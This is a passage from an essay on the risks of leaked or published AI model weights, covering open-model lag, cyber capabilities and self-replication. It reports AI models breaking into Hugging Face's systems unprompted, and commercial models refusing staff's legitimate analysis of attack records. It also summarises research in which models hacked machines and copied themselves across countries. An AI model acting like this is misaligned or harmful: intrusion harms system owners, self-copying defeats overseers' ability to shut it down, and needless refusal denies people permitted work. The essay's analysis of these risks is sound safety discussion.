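| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models therefore seem to be 3 to 7 months behind. The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune a model to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 sets of tests, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

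These gaps run from a closed model's release, while a leak can happen at any time. If an open-weight equivalent appears g months after the release, and the leak happens a months after the release, the leaked model offers something new for

g − a months

or not at all if a is larger than g. With a gap of five months, a leak four months after release matters for one month. If the weights leak three months before release, a is −3 and the period is eight months. By this reasoning, a company's unreleased models need the most protection.

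### When the harm does not fade

A few months can be long enough to do permanent damage. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 was available with weak safeguards and similar skill at building attacks. If Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, attackers could have started looking for those flaws at the same time as the defenders. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of an open rival, but AISI also describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

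Open-weight models also may not catch up in the most dangerous skills. Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A more worried developer might not publish at all. An index of general ability can also hide a larger gap in dangerous skills. Raschka puts another Chinese model, Kimi K3, only 95 days behind when its weights came out, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a much larger gap in exploiting software flaws.

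A leak could also shorten the gap by itself if the leaked model is good at AI research, because whoever obtains it can use it to build better models. Comparing the leaked model with what was available on the day of the leak would then understate the harm.

Even where the reasoning works, it applies only to the harm that one more model adds. If ten companies each release a dangerous model because the other nine have done so, each may be right that its own release made little difference, but the world still has ten dangerous models.

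### The case for publishing weights

Many people think that companies should publish model weights, but nobody proposes sending Ebola virus to anyone who asks for it. A laboratory can share a vaccine, or what it has learned about the virus, without sharing the virus itself, whereas with model weights the useful thing and the dangerous thing are the same file.

Open-weight models let people work without a company's permission. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava leaves using a phone with no signal. AISI adds that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to a particular task and rely on it not to change. Some safety research also needs access to the weights.

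Hugging Face needed an open-weight model after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. Its staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead. They finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, without sending any stolen passwords outside their systems.

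Siddharth Yadav, of the think tank ORF Middle East, argues that countries should build their cyber defences on open models. At the time, Anthropic was giving about 150 approved organisations access to its Mythos models, and Yadav points out that nobody drawing up such a list can predict who will be attacked next. AI companies could reduce the problem by approving victims within hours, but a hospital under attack, in Nairobi for example, may not have time to apply.

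Attackers also benefit from the freedom that helped Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

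*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, tries to weigh the costs of releasing models against the benefits. It estimates that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill perhaps 100,000 people a year on average. Most of those expected deaths come from a small added chance, somewhat over 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people. A 0.1% annual chance of 30 million deaths averages only 30,000 deaths a year, so an estimate of 100,000 needs an added chance of about 0.3% or a deadlier pandemic.

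The essay's author still concludes that publishing such models is probably beneficial overall, but does not advocate it. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and thinks published weights reduce it by helping independent safety researchers and making the public more aware of AI. Even a small reduction would be enough, because if a takeover killed all 8 billion people, lowering its probability by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives on average. But an equally small increase would reverse the conclusion, and the author acknowledges that published weights might also speed up AI development. One commenter objects that safety researchers mostly use small open-weight models, so publishing the most capable ones may add little.

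That calculation is too sensitive to justify publishing a model that can help make biological weapons. Publishing models without such abilities is much easier to justify, and CFG proposes deciding case by case, with more openness for models whose developers have shown them to be safe. Whether a leak is a safety accident therefore depends on the model. If a company could safely have published the weights, a leak may cost it money without putting anyone in danger.

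### Manheim's objection

In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, online by November 2024, the researcher David Manheim argues that people should stop using biological risk as a general analogy for AI risk. He gives three main differences. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences, while AI could also do harm through computers, governments, infrastructure and the economy. People have spent decades learning to control disease and prevent laboratory accidents, but most ways of reducing AI risk are untested. Biology also has mandatory standards and well-known organisations that receive reports, and he saw no equivalent for AI.

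The last difference has become smaller, because California and the European Union now each have an office that receives reports of serious AI incidents, although their rules leave large gaps. The first difference is harder to remove.

Commenters replied that pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, and that immunologists would hardly call their own field well understood. Manheim answered that biologists at least have established ways to find out whether something works, though these are expensive. He thinks AI developers can't verify that a system is safe without deploying it.

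A commenter named Steve made the more basic objection that an analogy is good or bad only for a particular point. He and Manheim have very similar hearts and blood vessels but probably different taste in films, so it makes no sense to ask whether they are alike in general. Manheim replied that people were using the comparison carelessly. He accepts narrow versions, such as treating COVID-19 as a lesson in acting early, but strongly opposes the claim that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens.

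Steve is right about how analogies work, and his test helps show where Manheim's differences matter. The range of things AI could harm affects what happens after a leak. Doctors know whom to monitor after a needle prick, but nobody can list every system that a stolen model might be used against. That range does not affect whether a tired engineer copies a file to the wrong folder, so lessons about preventing slips can still apply even if Manheim's criticism rules out lessons about controlling outbreaks.

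### A model that copies itself

A stolen file needs a person to copy it, but a capable model might be able to copy itself. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, although there is no sign that they copied their own weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could copy their own weights when instructed to.

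In one experiment, researchers told AI models to break into another computer, copy a set of weights there and start the copy running. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, succeeded in 33% of attempts, excluding runs in which it refused. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen one instruction, and it copied itself without further help to three more computers in turn, each in a different country, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, but it was copying an open-weight model's weights because it had no access to its own. To copy itself, a leading closed model would first have to get its weights past its developer's defences.

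The model of disease spread gives a rough idea of what these results mean. If each copy tries n suitable computers and succeeds with probability s, the average number of new copies it makes is

R = n × s

At a success rate of 33%, R is above 1 if each copy finds at least four suitable computers. A larger open-weight model succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first computer but only 6% on the third. At 6%, each copy would need to find at least 17 suitable computers. Real computers would also be harder targets, because the test computers had a simple flaw, no defences and chips powerful enough to run the model.

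*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) argues that current large models need so much computing power that their covert spread would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. A spreading model would depend on other people's computers, much as a virus depends on its host's cells. A bigger difference is that Ebola virus evolves through copying errors, some of which may help it spread, while a model that copies its weight file exactly does not evolve.

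However, a model can get past an obstacle by trying a different plan, without having to evolve. A model acting for itself therefore escapes more like a thief, although it spreads more like a pathogen than a stolen file does. In July, OpenAI was able to stop its models by shutting them down on its own machines. If the models had copied themselves to other people's computers, someone would have had to find and disable every copy.
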